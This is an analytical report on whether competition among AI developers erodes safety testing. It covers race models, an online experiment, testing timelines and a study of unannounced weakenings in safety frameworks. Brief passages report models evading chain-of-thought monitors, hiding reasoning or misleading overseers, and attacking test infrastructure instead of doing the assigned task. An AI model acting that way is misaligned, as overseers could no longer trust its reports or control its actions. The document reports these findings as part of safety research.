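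In those crowded races, companies keep going even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Say that AGI would bring the winner a gain of 10, that a catastrophe would cost every company 100, and that the risk of catastrophe is 20%. AGI is then worth −12 on average even to the company that achieves it (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100). But a company that drops out while three others continue still faces their catastrophe, and can expect −20. If it stays in as one of four equal competitors, and its presence leaves the risk unchanged, it can expect −18, because it has a one-in-four chance of winning the prize if all goes well. All four would do better if they all stopped, and none gains by stopping alone. (Anthropic has made a similar argument about its own commitments.)

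### When competition does not reduce safety

Even in this model, it matters who the competitor is. A government project that put safety ahead of speed could make private companies more cautious. A company that convincingly committed to going slowly could do the same, because its rivals would have less reason to hurry.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of players. In his model, players choose how tightly to restrict a technology that they will use to compete with one another. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but the chance of a catastrophe depends on whoever restricts it least. Two players are more reckless than one, but adding players beyond two reduces recklessness, at least when the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. This is because loosening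 restrictions slightly is less likely to decide the contest when there are many players. The gain from loosening them slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. That fraction is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten.

The difference probably comes from the models' set-ups rather than from a disagreement about AI, since Polborn is a co-author of the 2026 model as well. The players in his 2025 model have no budget to divide and no finishing line to reach first. Until somebody shows which set-up better describes AI developers, the number of companies alone is a poor guide to how much safety they will choose.

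Polborn also finds that all players in his model end up with the same safety restrictions, and that the preferences of the most reckless player determine how loose these can be. A player who is more careful than the rest falls behind without making a catastrophe any less likely. Safety frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors rest on much the same reasoning.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can even make companies too slow to launch. In its model, two companies decide whether to launch now or test for another period first. Launching early wins market share, but it also reveals whether the technology is dangerous, so a company can learn this from its rival's launch without taking the risk itself. The paper compares their decisions with those that would earn the two companies the most together. By that standard, competition makes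 them launch too early at lower levels of risk and wait too long at higher levels, when each hopes the other will go first. At still higher levels, competition makes no difference because neither would launch early anyway. These results rely on the assumption that a company can prevent further harm by withdrawing a dangerous product, which fits a faulty chatbot better than an AI that has escaped its developer's control.

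In the model from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies also sometimes hold back. Two evenly matched companies both pause while their technology is only slightly past the safety threshold, but race once it is far past it. One likely reason is that in this model each further step past the threshold adds no more danger than the last, and may add less, so companies already far past it have little to gain by stopping.

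### An experiment with 338 players

These results all follow from assumptions about rational developers. To study how people behave, Fernández Domingos and Han (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026) recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company in a race for "technological supremacy". Their main analysis covers 338 people.

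In each round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. A game had at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned points in each round, 1 each if both chose the safe move and 2 each if both chose the unsafe one. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. Participants received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more.

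Unsafe moves carried the risk of a "setback" that would wipe out a player's earnings from the race. The risk was the proportion of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had made six unsafe moves in nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing those earnings. Players who lost the race did not face this risk.

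These rules gave players a strong incentive to take a little risk. In a nine-round game in the 90% group, a player whose opponent always played safe could expect about 99 points by making a single unsafe move, which meant winning outright with a 10% risk of a setback. Playing safe in every round would have earned a tie and 59 points.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict how they played. The results supported neither. From the second round on, players made unsafe moves 56.4% of the time in the 90% group and 55.8% in the 60% group, and their attitude to risk did not significantly predict their choices.

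The researchers added the 10% group later, after players did not behave as the original model predicted. This group made unsafe moves 64.0% of the time. The difference from each of the other groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for sex, age, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also took part at different times, and 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people respond to the size of the risk.

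### What predicted unsafe moves

After these failures, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Such exploratory analysis is a normal part of research, but it is more likely to turn up coincidences than testing a prediction made in advance, because researchers can try many combinations.

The clearest pattern was that players who had just made a safe move were more likely to choose an unsafe one if their rival had just done so. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for a rival's unsafe move was 0.607 for these players (p = 0.002). Coefficients in this type of regression are logarithms of odds ratios, and e^0.607 is about 1.83, so the rival's unsafe move was associated with 83% higher odds of an unsafe move in response. That would raise a 50% probability of playing unsafe to about 65%.

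The size of the effect depends on the method. A simpler version of the regression gives a coefficient of 0.832, or odds 2.3 times as high. Fernández Domingos and Han also ran the type of analysis they had preregistered for testing attitudes to risk, which allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout. This analysis gives a coefficient of 0.282 (p = 0.057), or odds about 1.33 times as high. Part of the larger estimate may therefore reflect differences between pairs rather than players reacting to each other's latest move. The researchers warn against reading any of these coefficients as the causal effect of one move on the next.

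The evidence that falling behind leads to less safe choices is weaker. In the fullest regression, when both players had just played safe, each step a player was behind went with about 34% higher odds of an unsafe move (the coefficient for being ahead was −0.296 per step, p = 0.048). Leaving out the player's first move of the game shrank this coefficient to −0.238, and it was no longer significant (p = 0.113). When a player had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival, the same regression implies a slightly higher chance of another unsafe move if the player was ahead. In simpler regressions that don't separate these situations, being ahead also goes with slightly more unsafe play, though not significantly.

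The title *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* overstates what the experiment found. "Drives" implies that falling behind causes unsafe choices, but the effect of position comes from an exploratory analysis. It was barely significant in one version of the experiment, absent in another, and reversed in some situations. A title about players copying their rivals' unsafe moves would have fitted the data better, though it would still have needed a weaker verb.

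If falling behind affects players' choices, the reason could be calculation rather than the fear that Fernández Domingos and Han suggest. Only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback, so a losing player could make unsafe moves and collect the extra points without risking a setback unless they caught up. Giving randomly chosen players a head start could test whether position matters, and making losers face setbacks too could test for fear.

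Fernández Domingos and Han offer a computer simulation as further support. Simulated players follow one of four strategies, such as always playing unsafe or copying the rival's last move, and strategies that earn more tend to spread. The simulation reproduces the broad differences between the groups. But the researchers chose the strategies after seeing how people had played, and the version that fits best is one in which earnings have very little influence on which strategies spread. The simulation therefore shows only that copying could have produced the results.

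The experiment could not show whether competition makes people choose less safety, because every player had a competitor. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition can lead AI companies to invest less in responsible development than they would without it. Testing that claim on players would require a comparison group who developed the same technology alone, with the same rewards and risks.

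### From players to companies

A participant who suffered a setback lost a few pounds and hurt nobody else. A company whose model causes a disaster may lose far more, but other people may bear much of the harm. The larger stakes give a company reason to think harder than someone making quick choices online for a small bonus. But participants took risks in more than half of their moves even though only they would lose money, and a company that bears only part of the harm has less reason to avoid risks.

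Liability is the usual remedy for that. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all race. In the model, the size of a shared catastrophe does not deter companies, because they would suffer it whether they won or lost, but a well-designed liability that falls on the company responsible does. The setback in the experiment resembled such a liability, because it fell only on the winner and took everything the winner had earned in the race. Yet raising its maximum probability from 60% to 90% had no visible effect. This is a reason to doubt that people respond to small differences in the size of a penalty, though companies may be more sensitive to it than the players were, since they employ lawyers and buy insurance.

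Companies also know much less about each other than the players did. After every round, the players saw whether their rival had moved safely and how much risk the rival had built up. An AI developer sees a rival's release date and whatever the rival chooses to publish about its testing, so a developer that tends to match its rivals will be matching its own guess about how careful they are. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend more transparency, and Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, but the two concern different facts. A company may be tempted to cut its precautions if it knows that a rival is close, but it may have less reason to cut them if it also knows that the rival is being careful.

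Each player decided alone, whereas at a developer such as OpenAI, safety staff and advisers give their views before company leaders decide on a release. Staff whose job is to find problems might stop a company from copying a rival's shortcut. But they might make no difference if the leaders respond to rivals as the players did and can overrule them. An experiment could test this by having teams play, with one member of each team earning money only for avoiding setbacks. In some teams, that member could also veto unsafe moves.

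Reputation was also missing from the game. The players were anonymous and met for only one race, while a company's customers, employees and regulators can remember an accident for years. Concern for reputation may make companies more cautious, but they also have reputations for being first, and a developer that investors see as slow may raise less money in its next funding round.

Finally, players could only choose between a safe and an unsafe move. Unlike companies, they could not promise restraint or ask for a rule that would bind them both. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, self-interest may lead a company to support regulation or join a call for everyone to slow down, because a limit on all companies relieves it of the pressure to keep up.

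## Do AI developers test less when rivals are close?

The players in the experiment could see after every round how far ahead their rival was. AI companies have no official scoreboard, but the research organisation Epoch AI keeps something similar, a Capabilities Index that combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to take the lead by June 2026. These 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change three or four times while a company tested a new model for six months (26 weeks ÷ 7 ≈ 3.7).

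The seven weeks refer to models, not companies, and some of the 17 displaced a model from the same company. OpenAI, for example, stayed on top for more than six months because o1-mini led for 96 days and its replacement, o1, led for another 98. Epoch also counts any higher score as a new leader, even if the difference is well within the margin of error. It calculates the scores with hindsight, whereas executives deciding on a release had only a rough idea of where they stood.

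The developers had other reasons to hurry. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, points to the stock-market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing, the need to earn a return on enormous spending, and the risk that customers would switch to models that anyone can download and run more cheaply.

Rivals have been close almost continuously since early 2024, so it is hard to tell how their closeness affects testing. A fair comparison would need both long and short leads, and GPT-4's is the only lead that has lasted about a year.

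### From months to days

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed staff, that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI conceded that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

The published record gives a different impression. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list posted by the blogger miclchen, covers what developers and testers have disclosed about outsiders' access to unreleased models. (An AI model compiled the list, and the blogger checked only some of it.) According to GPT-4o's system card, outside red-teamers worked from early March to late June 2024, which gave them about two and a half months before the launch and six weeks after it. Some of the later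 work probably concerned voice features that OpenAI released that summer. Both accounts can be true, because outside red-teaming is separate from the company's own tests for catastrophic risks, and a company can shorten one without shortening the other.

The broader claim that OpenAI tests less because of its rivals comes mainly from a Financial Times report of April 2025. Eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had only days to evaluate recent models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that GPT-4 was tested for six months and a model called o3 for days, and that sources attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI. One unnamed tester called the new schedule "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless'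 AI push*). Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, also repeats the claim. All four articles draw on the same report, so they count as one piece of evidence.

That report also described less thorough testing. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models before some tests, which means training them further on specialised data, for instance in biology, to see how capable a determined person could make them. The Financial Times found that it had done this only with older, less capable models. The Decoder notes that the safety report for o3-mini gives a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o and none for anything newer. Testers had also worked on checkpoints, which are versions of a model still in development, and a former technical employee called this bad practice.

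OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient, that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models, and that no common standard requires fine-tuning. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

Automation probably explains some of the lost time. A computer can run thousands of fixed questions overnight, and a team that has tested five similar models can reuse some of that work on the sixth. But automation doesn't explain the missing fine-tuning, which takes custom data and outside experts, so a company that skips it is testing less.

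None of these articles gives a percentage drop in testing. Calculating one from "six months" and "days" would be a mistake, because six months was the whole testing period for GPT-4, while the days are how long particular testers had with later models.

The comparison is more consistent when limited to METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do without human help. Miclchen's list gives how much time METR had with five sets of OpenAI models, and Epoch's dates show which company was leading when METR did most of its work.

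| OpenAI model | Launch | METR's testing time | Leader during testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and o1-mini | September 2024 | 6 and 12 days | Anthropic |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Google |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Three weeks | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Two weeks | OpenAI |

(Google's entry is an inference. OpenAI's o1 lost the lead on 25 March 2025, the day Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

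METR did not get less testing time when OpenAI was behind, and it got more after the Financial Times report than it had for GPT-4.5. The table therefore counts against the view that testing time has fallen steadily as rivals have drawn closer. But five launches are far too few to rule out an effect of competition, and OpenAI may have given METR longer because of the bad publicity.

Anthropic, which has a stronger reputation for caution, has sometimes given outsiders less time than OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025. It had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February 2026, the same day as OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, received its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. It declined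 to give a formal assessment because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. Apollo's decision is better evidence of shallower testing than most, because it was reported in Anthropic's own system card and not by unnamed staff. It doesn't show that Anthropic chose the date because of OpenAI's launch, and these figures don't cover Anthropic's internal tests, which may have lasted much longer.

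For comparison, under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. METR received GPT-5 four weeks (about 20 business days) before its release, but most of the other periods on miclchen's list are shorter.

More testing days don't help if testers have the wrong version of the model. Before the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI found a problem with its safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that its own outside red-teamers confirmed the fix, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). But AISI could not verify the final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the safeguards worked, which may well have been right.

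### Missing and late reports

Three days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. Epoch's scores support that, with GPT-4.1 at 137.5 points and OpenAI's o3-mini, from January, at 141.4. If a stronger model has already passed the tests for catastrophic abilities, there is little reason to repeat them on a weaker one. That reasoning doesn't apply to tests of how a model treats users in distress, because a less capable model can be worse at that.

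OpenAI could not have said the same about o3-pro, which led Epoch's index for 58 days from June 2025 and also had no system card of its own. The model was o3 with more computing power for each answer. For a similar version of GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that results from the ordinary model were "strong proxies" and that it had not repeated the safety tests. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, objected that if the company had skipped a full assessment of o3-pro because the results would hardly differ, it should have said so. A sentence of explanation would not have delayed the release.

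Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Google described the March version as experimental and said it had already tested the model. If so, only the documentation was late, but members of the public were using the model in the meantime and could not check what the tests had found.

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without any such report. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and xAI published a model card in August. Grok 4 did not take the lead on Epoch's index, so it fits the picture in race models of a follower economising on precautions to catch up. It fits equally well with a young company that had not yet got round to writing reports.

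Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on Epoch's index on 18 November 2025. In an early December memo that reached the press, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI postponed work on advertising and several other products. It released GPT-5.2 on 11 December and regained the lead 23 days after losing it, though by a margin too small to be meaningful.

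The code red connects a rival's launch with a change in OpenAI's priorities more directly than any other case, and it seems to fit the narrowing of attention that threat rigidity predicts. But it can't be counted as evidence of less testing without knowing what happened to the safety team's schedule between the memo and the launch, which nobody has published. The projects known to have lost priority were commercial, and OpenAI published safety results with GPT-5.2.

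These cases involve prominent American companies, whose omissions journalists notice. Among large Chinese companies, missing reports are normal. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, examined 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). Only nine of the 31 had results available by the day of release. SemiAnalysis ignored general assurances that a company had run tests, and it did not count results for a main model toward its other sizes and versions, so o3-pro would probably not have met its standard either. The firm warns that the figure measures what outsiders can verify and doesn't prove that the companies skipped the tests. The figure also doesn't show whether competition affects testing, which would require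 comparing busier and quieter periods.

### GPT-6 Astra

In most of these cases, the company never explained its decisions, so outsiders can only guess about them. OpenAI explained much more about GPT-6 Astra, and it described a delay.

On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework. It announced this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Because of the conclusion, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls. These included isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection against theft of the model, and monitoring of its written reasoning for signs of dangerous actions. The company had also just paused some training because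 of the Hugging Face breach, which did not involve Astra.

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the testing behind this decision. Astra scored 100% on an automated test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then directed Astra at a well-protected web browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

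This sequence is relevant to OpenAI's 2025 argument that automated tests can do the work faster. OpenAI did not fully trust the perfect score from an existing automated test. It built a better one and brought in experts, which took part of the 25 days between the two announcements, and it evidently thought these steps were worth the wait.

OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were good enough. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face breach, giving the models opportunities to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked the infrastructure in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was low enough for release.

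Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the same day that OpenAI declared Astra Critical. Two days later, OpenAI began giving Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend access to paid ChatGPT users and software developers "over the coming days". It reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. It had warned that the safeguards would at first obstruct more legitimate work than it intended.

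The system card came out on release day. Besides cyberattacks, it covers tests on self-harm, on users under 18, and on malicious instructions hidden in web pages. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarises the card, also reports an unwelcome finding. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI monitors, and less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

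OpenAI showed small signs of haste. Six days after the launch, it revised the chapter of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the change log, the new text explains how the test based on the Hugging Face breach relates to Astra's training, and cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Readers needed both points on the first day to judge Astra's perfect result. Later that month, OpenAI corrected some medical scores because it had set up the test wrongly. But publicly recording corrections makes a company easier to trust than leaving the errors in place.

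### Do delays count against narrowing?

OpenAI had close rivals in August 2026, but it slowed down because its test results had reached a threshold that it had written in advance. This counts against the simple claim that a company under competitive pressure always puts speed first. OpenAI tested more deeply where the danger was greatest, and the range of topics in the system card suggests that it did not narrow its testing in other areas.

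It is harder to tell how much the delay hurt OpenAI, because the company never published an original release date and outsiders can't calculate how late Astra was. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first announcement, which is a little over half the median lead on Epoch's index. OpenAI also gave up less by being cautious, because it restricted the most dangerous functions and could sell everything else in the meantime. A company under pressure would find that arrangement attractive whether or not it was the safest one available.

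Astra's release two days after Fable 5.1 is weak evidence that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic. Preparing to release a model like Astra takes longer than that, so OpenAI must have started before Anthropic's launch. It could have brought the last step forward in response, or both companies could have been ready in the same week, as they had been in February.

The Michael Dukakis Institute praises OpenAI for disclosing facts against its own interest, but notes that OpenAI both defined the Critical level and judged that Astra had reached it. Outsiders can't tell whether a competitor has an equally dangerous model under a different label. This makes the Astra delay weaker evidence about the industry, since a company with a laxer threshold would have had no reason to delay.

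The delay also came only weeks after the Hugging Face breach, when politicians and journalists were watching OpenAI. Without that attention, the same test results might have led to a shorter pause, so we can't use Astra to separate the effect of a threshold from the effect of a recent scare.

Meta's case is weaker. In September 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He also suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so the delay supported his argument that companies can manage on their own. Without details of how long the delay lasted, what problem caused it or what tests Meta added, the only evidence is a favorable statement from the person with the most reason to make it. Companies also delay models that aren't ready, and safety is a more flattering reason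 to give.

Spending is another possible sign that safety work is holding up under competition. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* puts OpenAI's overhead for safety monitoring at 20% of computing power. That is a large share for a company in a race, but monitoring catches a model while it is misbehaving, whereas pre-release testing is supposed to catch the problem beforehand. A developer could therefore increase monitoring while cutting pre-release testing.

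### Models in use before their safeguards

Developers use new models internally, to write code and run experiments, well before customers get them. Release dates don't show this stage, which matters more as models improve.

Astra shows that a developer can start using a model before all its safeguards are in place. OpenAI paused the internal work that did not yet meet its new controls, so some staff must have been using the model without them. The system card describes two further measures as new: alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use, and a period of restricted access before it becomes widely available to staff as a coding agent. OpenAI had already tightened its controls after the July breach, so these additions do not mean that Astra previously had no safeguards. OpenAI could hardly have applied its rules for a Critical model before it had reason to think Astra was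 one, but it ran the tests that gave it that reason when the model was already in use.

Competition can affect how much a company tests a new model before using it internally, even when no launch is near. If the model speeds up the company's research, the company loses time against its rivals every week it leaves the model unused. Outsiders don't see the decision to start using the model or the tests that came before it.

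*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that in November 2026 more than two dozen people told Axios that the gap between the power of unreleased models and human control over them was widening dangerously fast. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the report, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees also feared that their leaders would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

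It is hard to dismiss so many sources at two companies as a few disgruntled employees, and OpenAI's own finding about Astra's chain of thought makes the claim about hidden reasoning credible. However, the sources mostly describe how the models behave. They feared that commercial pressure would prevail, but they did not report that their employers had cut a test short because of a rival.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, made a related complaint in October. He resigned and wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", and he blamed their culture more than any particular rule. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes him at length and identifies him as the lead writer of Astra's system card. A long and candid system card is not proof of careful decisions, since the person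 who led the work on this one didn't think the company was careful enough.

### Releases since October

Anthropic upgraded its strongest models on 9 November 2026. Fable 5.2, the version open to everyone, blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 did, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). The blocks apply to high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology, which an older model answers instead. The drop could mean that the filter now blocks fewer harmless requests, or that Anthropic accepts more risk to avoid losing customers to rivals. Telling which would require knowing how many dangerous requests got through the old filter and how many get through the new one.

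Three weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic planned to spend the extra six weeks moving technical staff to safety, security and alignment work and building computing systems that would make its models harder to steal. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model internally for research on future ones.

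Anthropic's pause is in one respect stronger evidence against narrowing than Astra's delay. Amodei said that no particular safety or security risk had forced the decision, and he described the setbacks as costly. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier, when investors would ordinarily expect a company to press ahead. But it had released Fable 5.2 that month, so its customers already had a recent product, and Amodei used the announcement to call for mandatory testing and stricter risk assessments that would also bind his competitors. The pause will cost Anthropic much more if a rival releases a better model before January.

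## What do revisions of published safety policies show?

Outsiders can't see much of what happens before a release, but they can read a developer's safety framework and compare it with saved copies of earlier versions. Changes in wording can have legal consequences, because a company that loosens a commitment leaves regulators less to enforce. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

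*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) contains the most systematic comparison of revisions. Zhu collected the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after companies promised to do so at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, along with any explanations the developers wrote for their revisions. Only seven of the twelve have issued more than one numbered or dated version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver.

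### Following a commitment from one version to the next

Zhu's unit is the commitment, a statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice with any word from "must" down to "may". For each of twelve pairs of consecutive versions, Zhu looked for every old commitment in the new text and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of mere recommendations. Commitments that appeared only in the new text counted as additions. The result was 710 commitment instances. (They are instances because a promise that survives several versions appears more than once.)

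A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strongly the developer is bound, what it will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Strength has four levels. "Must", "will" and plain statements of practice are the strongest, followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "could", and finally recommendations. Rewording at the same strength doesn't count. If a change makes a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu codes it as weakened.

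For each material change, Zhu then asked whether a reader of only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Meta's old framework ruled out releasing a "high"-risk model, while its new one permits release with sufficient safeguards. Meta listed the switch from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" in its change log, so Zhu codes the change as announced. Microsoft used to promise a discussion of possible improvements every six months and now promises one at least every twelve. It listed "adjusting the update cadence" in its change log but didn't disclose that the discussions may become rarer, so Zhu codes the change as partly announced. OpenAI promised in 2023 to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. Its 2025 text provides for outside evaluation only if OpenAI thinks a release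 warrants it. None of the twelve items in OpenAI's change log covers this difference, so Zhu codes the change as silent.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a developer's account does not identify. If M is the number of material changes in a revision, P the number partly announced and S the number silent, there are two versions of the rate:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

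Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its safety policy, from version 2.2 to 3.0, made 86 material changes. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and left out 27. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is 0.67 (58 of 86). The lenient rate, which counts only those left out, is 0.31 (27 of 86).

Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to more than 14,000 words, the longest in the study, and explains in detail why the company loosened commitments that bound only Anthropic. But it describes the changes by theme and lists few of them individually. A reader would not learn from it, for example, that Anthropic had dropped a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might require stronger safeguards.

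### What changed, and what developers announced

The table gives Zhu's counts for each revision. The percentages are strict and lenient silent revision rates. xAI has no rates because it never published an account of its changes.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | New | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
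| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, first version to 2 (2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 (2026) | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
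| xAI, four revisions (2025–26) | 43 | 23 | 22 | – | – |

When developers materially changed an existing commitment, they weakened, removed or relocated it 75% of the time (230 of 306 changes). The figure stays between 67% and 78% when any one company is left out, so the pattern does not depend on any single company.

The 75% figure is good evidence that old commitments were weakened much more often than they were strengthened, but it does not mean that frameworks lost three-quarters of their force. It excludes roughly 230 old commitments that did not change and 173 new ones. If additions count as changes too, just under half of all material changes loosened something. When a developer replaces a rule with a better one, the revision may be counted as a removal and an addition, and only the removal affects the 75%.

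In the eight revisions that came with an account, 64% of the 392 material changes were silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. These rates depend on how finely one divides the text. If a company loosens a dozen commitments with one decision and announces it in a sentence, that sentence may not identify most of them. When Zhu counted whole sections of the frameworks instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49%.

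Longer explanations did little to lower the rate. Itemised explanations may lower it, but eight revisions are too few to establish this. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines, which are copies of the document with every edit marked. It has published them for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu traced one redlined revision in full, from 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes, all marked in the redline. Anthropic's two written summaries of that revision mention only three of them.

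Developers sometimes change a policy without changing its version number. In March 2025 Meta replaced the file containing its framework but kept the label 1.1. The old file covered models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones, while the new file covered only those that exceed them.

### Why Zhu suspects decoupling

On the strict reading, developers failed to identify 70% of their weakenings (130 of 187) and 52% of their strengthenings (28 of 54). The odds that a change went unidentified were about twice as high for weakenings, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 45 (p = 0.022). The gap appears in seven of the eight revisions. It is widest in Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision, where the company clearly announced eight of its ten strengthenings and none of its six weakenings.

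Zhu compares two explanations from organisation theory. If structural secrecy were the cause, change-log writers would miss changes that colleagues made elsewhere, but they would miss strengthenings as often as weakenings. Decoupling predicts the pattern that Zhu found, because an organisation that displays rules to satisfy outsiders has a reason to be quieter about unflattering changes. Zhu does not claim that anyone hid changes on purpose. The writers may be proud of the new procedures they designed and write mostly about those.

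On the lenient reading, which counts vague mentions, the gap almost disappears, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings going entirely unmentioned (p = 0.74). Developers were more likely to mention the subject of a weakening only vaguely, as Microsoft did with its "cadence". Vagueness can be a way of avoiding embarrassment, but it would also be expected if weakenings tend to come in batches and new commitments one at a time.

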